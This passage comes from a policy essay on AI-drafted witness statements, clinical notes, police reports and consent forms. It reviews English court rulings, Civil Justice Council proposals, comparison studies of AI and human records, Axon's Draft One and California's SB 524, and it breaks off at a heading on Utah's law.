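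The trial judge ruled that this was coaching, which English law forbids, and halted the case because he thought a fair trial had become impossible. On appeal, the prosecution did not dispute that it was coaching. Quoting a 2005 decision, *R v Momodou*, the appeal judges explained that the ban exists because even an honest witness may change the emphasis of her evidence to fit what she thinks is a better memory of events.

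Even so, on 4 June 2026 the judges reversed the ruling and ordered a retrial. The complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently years before the trial and long before they turned to AI, and had also texted friends at the time. Only their answers in cross-examination were in doubt, and jurors could compare those with the AI's suggestions. The judges added that coaching normally happens in private, but here a jury could see everything the AI had provided.

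This last point may be too optimistic. The judges acknowledged that they did not know what the complainant had typed into the AI. A suggested answer is fairly harmless if it repeats what the witness has just told the chatbot, but not if the chatbot made it up, and the output alone may not show which happened.

The judges still wanted all witnesses to be "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI, and warned that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding the evidence. But this prosecution could continue because the police had recorded the complainant's own words before any software was involved.

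### A declaration that AI did not write the statement

In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council's interim report proposed a stricter rule on AI use for trial witness statements than for pleadings. If lawyers helped to prepare a trial statement, it would have to include a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate its content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The rule would apply in all the civil courts, not only those that use Practice Direction 57AC, but would exempt transcription and the correction of spelling or grammar. For pleadings and for statements not intended for trial, it would be enough to name the lawyer who takes responsibility for them.

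The line between correcting grammar and rephrasing is hard to draw. The working group listed grammar checks as an administrative use that nobody needs to declare. But it also thought that a lawyer who used AI to improve the grammar or wording of a witness's account would appear to go beyond what the practice direction permits.

The declaration would not have helped much in *Godwin* either, even if it had covered people without lawyers. By their own account, Jason and his former wife had used ChatGPT only for permitted purposes, so they could have signed it. The judge could not check that account, and he would have had to take the declaration on trust too.

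The professional bodies mostly supported a declaration. The law firm CMS reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, were both in favour. The Bar Council argued that many tools suggest text and might lead a witness to conclusions she would not have reached alone.

Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words, but thought a declaration on AI use would be "overkill". The association predicted side disputes about who had used what software, which would add cost and delay. It added that a witness may rely on documents that AI helped to write, such as a work email, so traces of AI can appear in a statement she honestly wrote herself. It preferred guidance to a formal rule.

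A related objection is that nobody can enforce the declaration. *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements*, written by a barrister for Doughty Street Chambers, casts doubt on whether software or human readers can reliably tell that someone has used AI in a legal document, unless there is an admission, an audit trail or an obvious sign. If so, the rule will mainly catch people who are honest or careless. It might still do some good, since most witnesses are not trying to cheat, and a declaration would at least prompt a solicitor to ask how the statement was written.

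The Council published an update on the consultation on 30 June, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quotes its concern that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways hard to see. But the working group recognised that many of these worries were not new, and that statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination might already be sufficient.

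By October it had decided that they were not. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the final version would have a witness of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of her statement. The group stressed that it cared about the result, not the tool. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* says the report makes 15 recommendations, including urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers. The recommendations are not yet law, because the committee that writes the civil procedure rules would first have to turn them into a practice direction.

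"Influenced" covers much more than "generated". Suppose a claimant asks a chatbot what she has to prove, learns that it matters whether the floor was wet, and then writes every word of her statement herself. AI has generated none of it, but may well have influenced what she put in. She could sign the declaration in good faith without having noticed the influence. The declaration would not cover the same explanation from a lawyer.

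Questioning witnesses in court may achieve more than adding another form. The law firm Ashurst recommends that lawyers who doubt a statement ask the witness whether she used AI and how. It mentions *Matter of Weber*, in which an expert's evidence was weakened because he could not recall the prompts he had given the AI.

### New South Wales and King County

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has gone further than the Civil Justice Council's interim proposals in England, which covered only statements for trial. According to the Council's summary, a practice note from the state's Chief Justice requires every affidavit or witness statement to contain a statement that AI was not used to generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party may ask permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit to a witness statement, if it gives detailed information about what it intends to do. The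 summary includes no such exception for the text of the witness's own evidence.

Similarly, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced in a memo quoted by EFF that it would not accept "any police narratives that were produced with the assistance of AI". Such a ban has more force than a declaration because officers want prosecutors to take their cases. But it is no easier to check when a product such as Draft One doesn't keep the first draft.

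The prosecutors' reasons also differed from those of the English judges. They had "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now", and hoped that such reports would be reliable in the near future. Because their objection was to the error rate, they could lift the ban if the software improved. Someone who holds the own-words view strictly would still object, because even a perfectly accurate paraphrase removes the witness's hesitations and replaces her choice of words.

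### When a summary becomes the witness's statement

The Jencks Act of 1957, an American federal law, sets a test for when a record of what someone said counts as that person's own statement. Under the Act, once a prosecution witness has testified in a criminal trial, the defence can obtain the witness's earlier statements and check them for contradictions.

In *Palermo v. United States* (1959), a tax evasion case, the defence asked for a government agent's memorandum of a meeting with a man who later testified. The meeting had lasted about three and a half hours, and the memorandum ran to about 600 words. The Supreme Court held that the defence was not entitled to it. The Jencks Act covered written statements that the witness had signed or otherwise approved, and substantially verbatim records made at the time, but not an agent's summary. The justices thought it would be unfair to attack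 a witness with words that reflected somebody else's selection and interpretation.

This is close to the own-words view, and it applies naturally to AI. A recording or faithful transcript of a police interview would probably count as the witness's statement, but a language model's summary of it would not, because the model has chosen what to include, as the agent did in *Palermo*.

But the position changes once the witness signs. The Act treats a written statement that she has made and signed or approved as hers, and a court would probably treat an AI summary that she had read and adopted the same way. The defence could then confront her with "at 40 mph" as her own earlier words. People who think a signer should answer for the whole text will not find this odd. Defenders of the own-words view see it as the main danger, because she can sign in a few seconds and the software's wording then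 counts as hers.

*Palermo* is awkward for them too. The Court protected the witness from a summary by keeping it from the defence, who might have found something useful in it. In 1959 the alternative to a summary was often no record at all. Now that a phone can record the whole conversation, a court has less need to choose between a bad summary and nothing.

### Lawyers and police have always rewritten statements

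Witnesses have rarely written their own statements. Solicitors and police officers write them, as an officer did in the Kent domestic abuse case. Mishcon de Reya found the treatment of the *Godwin* witnesses "somewhat draconian", partly because nobody seriously suggested that ChatGPT had invented any facts. The firm saw no material difference in outcome between help from AI and help from a lawyer. Doughty Street Chambers reports a similar argument about word processors, which already offer predictive text, synonyms and suggested phrasing.

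English judges also objected to lawyers rewriting witness statements. Radcliffe Chambers' *Preparing for witness evidence at trial* (2021) told barristers and solicitors that a statement should no longer be "constructed and refined over many iterations" using documents and lawyers' drafting. The courts were trying to end this practice, so the fact that lawyers have long done it is a poor reason to allow it with AI.

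A lawyer who follows the practice direction must also keep a record of the interview, stay within it and sign a certificate, and his regulator can discipline him if the certificate is false. None of these constraints applied to Jason Godwin's ChatGPT session.

These are differences in how people use the tool, however, and a law firm could remove most of them. It could give the software only the interview transcript, forbid it to add anything, and keep the transcript and every draft for inspection. A solicitor could then sign the usual certificate. The remaining question would be whether the software follows its instructions at least as well as a tired trainee does, and no principle about a witness's own words can settle that. The objection therefore defeats a ban on AI as such, but not the demand that someone be able to trace the statement's contents back to the witness. For that reason,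 practitioners' advice is converging on a modest step, with both Mishcon de Reya and Proctor telling people who use AI on a statement to keep the first draft.

The own-words rule also puts poorer witnesses at a disadvantage. A company director with a good solicitor can submit a clear, well-ordered statement that someone else wrote, and the court will accept it if the solicitor has followed the rules. If a person without a lawyer gets similar help from a chatbot, the judge may distrust all her evidence. CMS notes that in May 2026 the AI law firm Garfield won its first trial, over a freelancer's unpaid fees, with witness statements it had prepared. But the firm takes only claims of up to £10,000, for which the rules on statements are much looser.

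Judge Klein found "no good reason" for Jason and his former wife to use ChatGPT because they could manage without it, which suggests that he might have been more understanding of someone who could not. Doughty Street Chambers mentions people with learning difficulties or little education, whom AI could help to express themselves more clearly. Such a witness may remember an event well but be unable to write it down in an order that a stranger can follow. If nobody is available to interview her properly, a strict ban on rephrasing could keep part of what she remembers out of court.

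## The case that AI improves what people sign

Supporters of a third view of AI-written records point to people who could gain a lot from an AI draft, such as a witness who struggles to write. They accept that AI drafts contain mistakes, but object that critics compare the drafts with a perfect record, which hardly anyone has ever signed. Without AI, an officer writes up an interview from memory and a page of notes, a doctor finishes her charts after the last patient has gone home, and a patient signs a consent form that she can't follow. If the AI version is more complete or easier to understand than these, people are signing a better text than before, even with some errors in it.

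This case depends on two factual claims: that people's own records are poor, and that AI drafts are better by the time someone signs them. The evidence is good for the first claim but mixed for the second, where the results seem to depend heavily on what information the human writers had to work from.

### How much people leave out

*Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000) compared investigators' notes from 20 interviews with children about suspected abuse with audiotapes of those interviews. The notes were supposed to be verbatim, but they left out 25% of the relevant details the children gave and 57% of what the interviewers said.

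The missing questions matter as much as the missing answers. "He had a knife" is more convincing as a reply to "What happened?" than as a reply to "Did he have a knife?", because the second question has already mentioned the knife. In Israel, Lamb and colleagues found that the notes matched only 44% of the children's details to the right type of question. The errors consistently made the questions look more open than they had been, so a judge who read the notes would have thought the children had volunteered more than they did.

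*From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (Milne, Nunan and colleagues, 2022) compared recordings of 15 police interviews in the United Kingdom, mostly about thefts, with the statements that officers wrote by hand and witnesses or victims signed as accurate. All 15 statements contained errors, and 13 included details that the interviewee had never mentioned. Of roughly 3,570 details that the researchers coded, 520 were omissions, 252 additions and 209 distortions.

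Some of the changes closely resemble the AI errors that worry critics, though no software was involved. "Few of the lads" became "gang of youths". One witness said, "I didn't actually see any damage", and the officer left it out. Another statement included "There were no obstructions to my view", although the witness had said nothing of the kind. A witness who couldn't hear what people were saying signed a statement that began its account of their conversation with "I recall the conversation".

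Milne and colleagues summarise earlier research in which 13 American police investigators omitted from their reports 68% of what a mock witness had told them. Of the missing information, 40% was relevant to the crime. In medicine, O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that nurses did not document 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed aloud, or 20.8% of the interventions.

These figures probably overstate the harm, because a good statement should leave some details out, and a count of missing details gives trivial and vital ones equal weight. The samples are also small. But additions are harder to excuse, and only two statements had none.

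Bad human notes are an argument for recording interviews, not for using AI, and this is the larger difficulty for the view. An officer with a scribe product has both a recording and a language model, so if his report improves, the recording may be the main reason. Lamb's team concluded that investigators should record interviews electronically, and Milne's that police should film them. Neither proposed better software for writing statements. May and Milne warn in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* that AI is entering investigations quickly and "without acceptable scientific standards".

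### Eleven AI scribes against clinicians

In the best-known direct comparison, AI scribes wrote worse notes than clinicians did. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded actors playing patients in five primary care visits. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribe products and 18 clinicians then wrote notes from the same recordings. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were written by AI, scored each note out of 50 across ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

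The clinicians won all five cases. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) lists the scores.

| Recorded visit | Clinicians | AI scribes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with loud background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | Yes |
| Chest pain, both speakers wearing masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | Yes |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | 38.4 | 32.8 | Yes |
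| Pharmacy visit, patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | No |
| New patient, both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | No |

More than half of the combined gap comes from the noisy back pain visit. Without it, the clinicians lead by about five points on average. That visit should still count, because clinics are noisy and the clinicians coped with the same recording. AI notes also scored lower on all ten qualities, and the gap was widest in thoroughness, where people who hold this view expect software to do best.

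Supporters can fairly reply that the clinicians in this test wrote from a recording rather than from memory, and were not working under real conditions, with another patient waiting. Reddy's result therefore shows that a clinician who can listen to a recording of the visit writes a better note than the average AI scribe, but few clinicians do this for every patient. It does not show how the AI would compare with the notes clinicians write now.

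The average may also hide good products. Federal Practitioner reports that contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors, so a hospital can't tell whether the best of the 11 matched the clinicians. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon, pointed out in the same article that the raters saw unedited drafts, whereas clinicians normally correct a note before it goes in the patient's chart.

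### Against the notes that clinicians usually write

A much smaller study came closer to the comparison needed to test this view. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports scores for 18 pairs of outpatient notes. For each appointment, the clinician wrote one note in the usual way and an AI scribe wrote the other. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes scored much higher on organisation and thoroughness but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83 for the clinicians' notes).

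Eighteen pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the scores aren't comparable with Reddy's because the raters, products and scales differed. Still, the two results are compatible, because clinicians seem to write thorough notes when they have a recording and enough time, and less thorough ones on an ordinary working day. O'Kane and colleagues report a similar trade-off in direct comparisons elsewhere. AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details.

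Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who reads the record. The next doctor may well ask about allergies if a note doesn't mention them, but she may not if it wrongly says the patient has none. A busy clinic whose main problem is thin notes might still be better off with fuller drafts that occasionally invent details, provided someone catches the inventions. The trade is riskier in a witness statement, where an invented detail can be used as evidence against someone.

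Two other comparisons suggest that good AI scribes write notes nearly as well as people do, but not clearly better. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, specialists and an AI product from the company Suki each wrote notes for 97 recorded visits, and blinded reviewers scored the specialists' notes very slightly higher. The study came from people describing their own platform, so independent replication would help. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes, whom some hospitals pay to follow doctors and take notes. Across 710 emergency visits, the AI's notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children. Doctors using the AI also typed more of the note themselves and spent longer on it.

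### Discharge notes in a Seoul emergency department

The most detailed support for this view comes from South Korea. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested drafts both before and after doctors edited them. Testing the edited drafts matters because those are the ones a doctor would sign.

Six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they returned to the same cases in a different order, this time editing drafts from a small language model that the team had trained on the hospital's notes. Three senior doctors then scored the handwritten notes, the raw drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

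| Average score | Doctor alone | AI draft | AI draft edited by doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes did better on every measure than the notes the doctors wrote unaided. But the raters judged that the doctors' edits made the AI drafts slightly less complete and less correct, as well as shorter. For five of the six doctors, the edited note was closer in wording to the AI's draft than to the doctor's own unaided note. People who hold the own-words view would find that alarming in a witness statement, but it is probably harmless in a discharge note, because the reader wants to know about the patient and doesn't much care how the doctor phrases things.

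Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for errors. They found one fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in. Six drafts omitted something, and 21 of the 36 notes that the doctors wrote by hand for those cases left out the same item.

Song's team took this as a sign that the missing items were unimportant. That may be right, and it helps the case for AI, because it is hard to blame software for an omission most doctors would make anyway. But 15 of the 36 notes did include the item, so some doctors evidently thought it worth writing down. Another possibility is that doctors and software tend to overlook the same things, in which case a doctor who reviews the draft is unlikely to add them.

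The scores also call for some caution. The raters saw each AI draft up to six times and might have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time each rater saw a case, the edited notes were still more useful than the handwritten ones, but no longer significantly better on the other measures. The raters also agreed rather poorly about correctness. Finally, the model worked from records that doctors had already typed, such as the initial emergency record, so the study did not test it on conversations. Reddy's products did work from conversations, and they did worst on the noisy recording.

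### Time saved in clinics

Doctors mostly adopt scribes to save time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a study of 8,581 clinicians by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, April 2026), measured how much time adopters saved. It used electronic health record logs to compare the change in each adopter's working time after getting a scribe with the change over the same period among clinicians without one.

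The 1,809 adopters spent about 10% less time on documentation, or 16 fewer minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, or 3%, so they spent some of the time saved on other tasks in the same system. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks. The time they spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly, which is disappointing because many doctors hope the product will reduce it.

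Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation time, but only 32% of users used it that often, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Most adopters had also chosen to take part, so they may have got more out of the software than reluctant colleagues would.

The randomised trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* avoids that problem. It tested two products and was funded mainly by the University of California, Los Angeles. One product, Nabla, reduced the time clinicians spent in notes compared with a control group. The trial's conclusions do not report a similar saving for the other, DAX. Clinicians reported that both products "occasionally" produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

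Saving sixteen minutes a day is a real benefit, but it doesn't by itself show that people are signing better records. It may even be evidence against that, because the surest way to save time with a draft is to read it quickly. A hospital that wants careful review should expect modest time savings and would have reason to worry about dramatic ones. O'Kane and colleagues also found that several studies reporting faster note-writing reported longer notes, which take more time to read.

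Clinicians often say they feel better with a scribe. In the largest survey that O'Kane and colleagues cite, the share with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Rebecca Mishuris, a senior author of the JAMA study, doubts that the minutes saved can account for such improvements. Doctors may feel better because they can look at their patients instead of typing, and clinicians in other studies did report giving patients their undivided attention. If patients then say more, the AI has a better source to work from. That would be a good argument that AI improves what people sign, but the studies of note quality can't test it because they start from a finished conversation.

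### Time and quality in police reports

There is less evidence on police reports, and it is less encouraging. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of Axon's AI report-writing tool, Draft One, with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Across 755 reports, the officers with AI were not significantly faster, although Axon's publicity had quoted an officer whose agency saw an 82% cut in report-writing time.

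A null result can mean that a trial was too small to detect a difference. The main estimate here was very imprecise because a few reports took an extremely long time. But among reports that took less than four hours, the AI group was about two minutes slower on average, and the margin of error allows for a saving of at most around six minutes on a report that takes about 50 minutes, which is far less than 82%.

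Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Officers already use templates for common offences, and much of a report is data entry that Draft One doesn't do, such as creating a separate record for every person and piece of property. Reviewing the draft also takes time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF reports that the deputy chief blamed the time officers spent reading its drafts.

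Adams and a later team tested whether Draft One improved the reports by giving 80 reports from the randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had an average of nearly 22 years' experience of approving reports. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the technology, 20 of the reports were AI drafts that officers had finished. The supervisors did not know which ones. They rated the AI reports about the same as the others overall but lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

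This is weaker evidence than it may sound. The supervisors judged how accurate a report seemed, rather than checking it against the footage. Accuracy was also one of six qualities they rated, and when six are tested, one will sometimes show a result this strong by chance, although all six leaned against the AI. Supervisors would have approved only about 22% of the reports at the first attempt, whether or not officers had used AI. So ordinary police reports do need improvement, as supporters of AI drafting say, but Draft One didn't fix them.

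Police in Hertfordshire, England, tried ADA, a program that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The officer and the victim agree on the final version, and the victim signs it. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that the program helped officers who struggled to write statements, while experienced officers wrote better ones without it. Its statements had an academic style, used words that witnesses don't normally use and contained small errors and omissions. Extra checking offset some of the productivity gains. The ACLU quotes Adams as putting the net effect at 18.5 extra minutes per incident.

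Most of the officers whom Walley and Glasspoole-Bird interviewed liked being able to concentrate on the victim instead of typing, much as doctors do. The evaluation covered only the first version of ADA and a small number of test statements, and a second version was ready for trials by the time the evaluation was published. During the Manchester trial, Draft One ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Newer software may well write better reports, but the departments that bought the older versions had no independent evidence that the software improved anything.

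### Simpler consent forms

The view is easier to argue for with consent forms, because few people would defend the existing ones. Even professionals skip the small print. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which a third of general practitioners had not read the terms and conditions of their AI scribes.

In *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, Ali and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simplify the surgical consent forms of 15 American academic medical centres. The average reading level fell from that of a first-year college student to that of a 13- or 14-year-old, about the level of the average American adult. Doctors and a malpractice defence lawyer reviewed the new versions and judged that they kept the medical and legal content.

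Surgeons' own explanations are easy to improve on. In *Large Language Model-Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation*, Decker and colleagues (2023) compared the two for common operations. The chatbot's text was easier to read and described the benefits of surgery and the alternatives to it more completely. There was no significant difference in how completely the two described the risks.

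The usual readability formulas, however, measure the length of sentences and words, not whether the reader understands them. "You may die" scores very well whether or not the patient grasps how likely it is. Tests on readers are more informative, and O'Kane and colleagues mention one in which AI-written plain-language summaries improved patients' understanding of eye care. That is promising, but a summary can only help patients understand what it contains.

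Leaving details out of a shorter text can change people's decisions. O'Kane and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked patients whether they would agree to an AI scribe in the consulting room. After a brief explanation, 81.6% agreed. After a fuller one, which covered data storage and the involvement of companies, only 55.3% did. A lawyer checking the brief version line by line might have found no errors, yet it seems to have left out information that would have changed the answers of roughly a quarter of patients.

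Long consent forms bury details such as how data will be stored, and a patient who gives up on page two never reaches them. A good AI summary could put them first. But a hospital or drug company that wants people to agree has an interest in a summary that doesn't, and it can choose the prompt used to write it.

### Key information first

American law already requires a sort of summary in research consent forms. Since 2019, the Common Rule, which covers most studies that federal agencies run or pay for, has required consent to begin with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help someone understand why she might or might not want to take part. An ethics committee, known as an institutional review board, has to approve the consent process.

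A language model is an obvious choice for writing that opening page, since it can work from the full form and the committee checks the result. The rule is also a useful test for AI summaries in general. It requires reasons to refuse as well as reasons to agree, and a summary that only shortens every section of the form in proportion would fail it.

The Common Rule does not state which text governs if the key information and the full form conflict. Suppose the first page lists four clinic visits and page nine lists six. Both pages are part of the form the participant signs, so she has agreed to both. In a contract, a court would have to pick one. But a research participant can leave at any time, and the form may not make her waive her legal rights, so the researchers can't hold her to the last two visits. They need to know whether she understood what she was agreeing to. If the mistake concerned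 a serious risk, pointing to page nine would be a poor defence.

The conflict is harder when the summary is a separate document, as in the US Supreme Court case *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011). American employers must give staff a plain-language summary of their pension plan, and CIGNA's summary had misled employees about a change to their plan. The Court held that the summary was not part of the plan, so employees could not enforce it as if it were. But it also held that judges might be able to grant other remedies, including rewriting the plan or making those responsible pay for the harm. Courts could treat a hospital that hands out a misleading AI summary in much the same way.

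The Common Rule allows researchers to explain a study aloud, often to someone who can't read the full form, and have her sign only a short statement that they have done so. A separate written summary sets out what they will tell her, and the review board must approve it. A witness watches the conversation and signs both documents, the researcher signs the summary, and the participant takes home a copy of each.

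## The case for keeping the recording and the first draft

A fourth view is that AI may draft witness statements, police reports and clinical notes, as long as anyone the record affects can later compare it with its source. This would extend a protection that research participants already have. A participant who later disagrees with the researchers about what they told her can produce the written summary she took home.

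Supporters want institutions to keep both the recording, which shows what people said, and the first draft, which shows what the software wrote. They don't have to believe that AI drafts are accurate or that signers read them carefully. Each record is much less useful alone. A defence lawyer who has only the recording can find a mistake in a police report but can't tell whether the officer or the software made it. If she has only the first draft, she can see what the officer changed but not whether the draft matched the conversation.

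### Disputed confessions and the tape recorder

Police forces had a similar argument about confessions half a century ago. An officer would question a suspect, write down what the suspect had supposedly said, and either ask him to sign it or read the notes to the jury. Suspects often claimed that officers had invented the words, a practice known in Britain and Australia as "verballing". The jury then had to decide whether to believe the officer or the defendant, usually with no independent evidence of what either had said.

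A signature did not settle such disputes. In 1975, the English Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of three London youths who had signed confessions after the death of a man named Maxwell Confait. The case helped prompt a royal commission, and the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 followed. The Act required the Home Secretary to issue a code of practice on tape-recording police station interviews with suspects. Under the early code, an officer recorded the interview on at least two tapes, sealed one in front of the suspect and asked him to sign the label, so the suspect was now vouching for a tape instead of the officer's wording.

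In *McKinney v The Queen* (1991), a majority of the High Court of Australia held that judges should warn jurors about the danger of convicting on a disputed police account of a confession in custody if nothing reliable corroborated it. The majority reasoned that officers could fabricate such an account more easily than a suspect, alone with them, could find evidence to challenge it. They also noted that reliable recording equipment was increasingly available. New South Wales later barred most unrecorded admissions to serious offences from evidence unless the police had a reasonable excuse for not recording them.

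When police can't practicably record the questioning of a suspect, Australian federal law requires them to write down what he said, read it back to him and record the reading. He can interrupt the reading to point out mistakes, so his objections are recorded even if the officer ignores them.

English police officers kept writing summaries of interviews after they began taping them, and busy lawyers often read only the summaries. But a lawyer who doubted a summary could ask for the tape, and an honest officer could use it to answer a false accusation.

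A person misquoted by software faces much the same difficulty as a suspect verballed by police, even though verballing was mostly lying and software has no motive to lie. Without a recording, she has only her word against a signed document.

### How Draft One makes a report

The workflow in Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026, revised in May) begins about five minutes after an officer stops recording, once the system has uploaded and transcribed the audio. The officer chooses one or more recordings, enters the incident type, the severity of any charge and whether he made an arrest, and picks a length, from around 200 words to 600–800. The software analyses the transcript and suggests details to add, which he can type or speak. Axon tells him not to worry about grammar because Draft One will "polish" his details and work them into the narrative. After reading a preview, he can ask for a shorter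 or longer version, add more details, discard the draft or insert it into the report editor.

To submit the report, the officer types his name under an acknowledgement. He confirms that he has reviewed the text and that it matches his recollection, and declares, "If needed, I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report." Each agency can reword the acknowledgement. In the web browser version, an officer can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before he has to sign anything.

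Some of Draft One's settings fit awkwardly with a promise about recollection. An agency can let officers generate drafts from colleagues' recordings. By default, someone in a newly created user role can't watch the footage but can still read the transcript and use Draft One. An officer could therefore, in principle, generate a report on an event he neither attended nor watched.

Draft One is also off by default for felonies and for incidents that ended in an arrest, but an agency can switch it on for both. If the software blocks an officer and he changes the incident type to get a draft, the audit trail shows it. Axon therefore keeps a fairly detailed record of how officers use the product, but the dispute has been about the text of the drafts.

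### What happened to the first draft

In July 2025, EFF reported that Axon's Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version except the text the officer submitted. Axon's senior product manager for generative AI had said in a recorded discussion that this was "by design" and that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, saying that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report he is typing.

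The comparison is weak because a typed draft has one author, while software writes a Draft One report before an officer edits it. EFF argues that this process creates two records, the one Axon's software sends to the officer and the one the officer sends back. The point about disclosure headaches is more candid, but it also supports keeping the first draft, which creates work for prosecutors because defence lawyers have good reasons to ask for it.

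Axon could evidently collect data about Draft One when it chose to. A representative told police in Frederick, Colorado, that there was no filter for finding Draft One reports, then wrote again to say that Axon tracked them internally and had exported the list. In a June 2025 notice, Axon (2025) described a project to analyse edits to drafts. It would remove personal information from summaries of the transcripts and could keep the summaries for up to seven years, unless the customer asked for earlier deletion.

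Axon has since announced an option to retain original drafts, due in December 2025, and linked it to new legislation. The system saves the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it and began editing, but not the edited versions in between. An administrator can download the saved draft as a text file. The option is available only in the United States and is off by default, so an agency that uses Draft One with its default settings still loses its first drafts.

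Even an agency that turns the option on may not be able to tell the officer's words from the software's. Draft One blends details the officer types or speaks into the draft, but Axon does not store them separately. The audit trail shows only that he gave some. Suppose a retained draft includes the sentence "I smelled alcohol on his breath", and nobody mentions alcohol in the recording. The officer may have typed it, or the software may have added it without any basis. The file is labelled as AI-generated either way, so only the officer can say which happened, and keeping the draft was supposed to avoid relying on his word. Saving a few lines of typed notes would fix this.

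### California's SB 524

On 10 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law that prompted the change, according to KVPR (2025), a public radio station in Fresno, where police already used Draft One. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *SB 524*, a guide for public agencies by the law firm AW Attorneys. AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the law's short text.

Each law enforcement agency must have a policy requiring any report written wholly or partly with AI to name every AI program used and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on each page or within the text. A standard sentence also gives agency staff something to search for, as they did in Palm Beach County.

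The officer must also sign the report to verify that he has reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct". This is a stronger promise than Axon's default wording, which refers to his recollection. Taken literally, it may be too strong, because much of a police report is what other people told the officer, and he can usually vouch only that they said it.

The retention clause requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. "First draft" here means the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". That definition relies on a clear division between the software's work and the officer's, which Draft One blurs by letting the officer add details. It is also unclear which text is the initial one if the officer reads a preview, adds a detail and generates another preview.

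An earlier version of the bill, posted on LegiPlex, would have required agencies to keep every draft and the software to record every change. The final law requires much less. A lawyer who has the first draft and the signed report can use ordinary software to find every difference between them, but can't tell who made which changes if a supervisor also edited the text.

Under the next clause, no draft counts as the officer's statement. Without it, a defence lawyer could treat the AI's text as the officer's own words and accuse him of changing his story when he had only corrected a mistake. The clause avoids the problem the Supreme Court saw in *Palermo*, of attacking a witness with someone else's summary. The lawyer can presumably still ask the officer about differences between the draft and his statement, because the clause does not make the draft secret or bar it from evidence.

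The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio went into the report, if any. I

 identification is all that this clause requires, however: nothing in SB 524 obliges an agency to keep the footage itself. Other rules may do so, but an agency could comply with this law and be left with a signed report, a first draft and the file name of a recording it has deleted. For the view that people must be able to check a record against its source, that is the law's biggest gap.

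The law also bars vendors such as Axon from selling or sharing the information that police give them, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. Vendors may still access the data for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or "system refinement", which gives them broad permission to study police records.

The law's definition of AI is narrower than it first looks, and applies to systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and asks for a report, though a court could read the definition's broad opening words differently. The law also sets no penalty and doesn't specify how a court should treat a report that breaks the rules.

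### Utah's SB 180 and the bills of 2026

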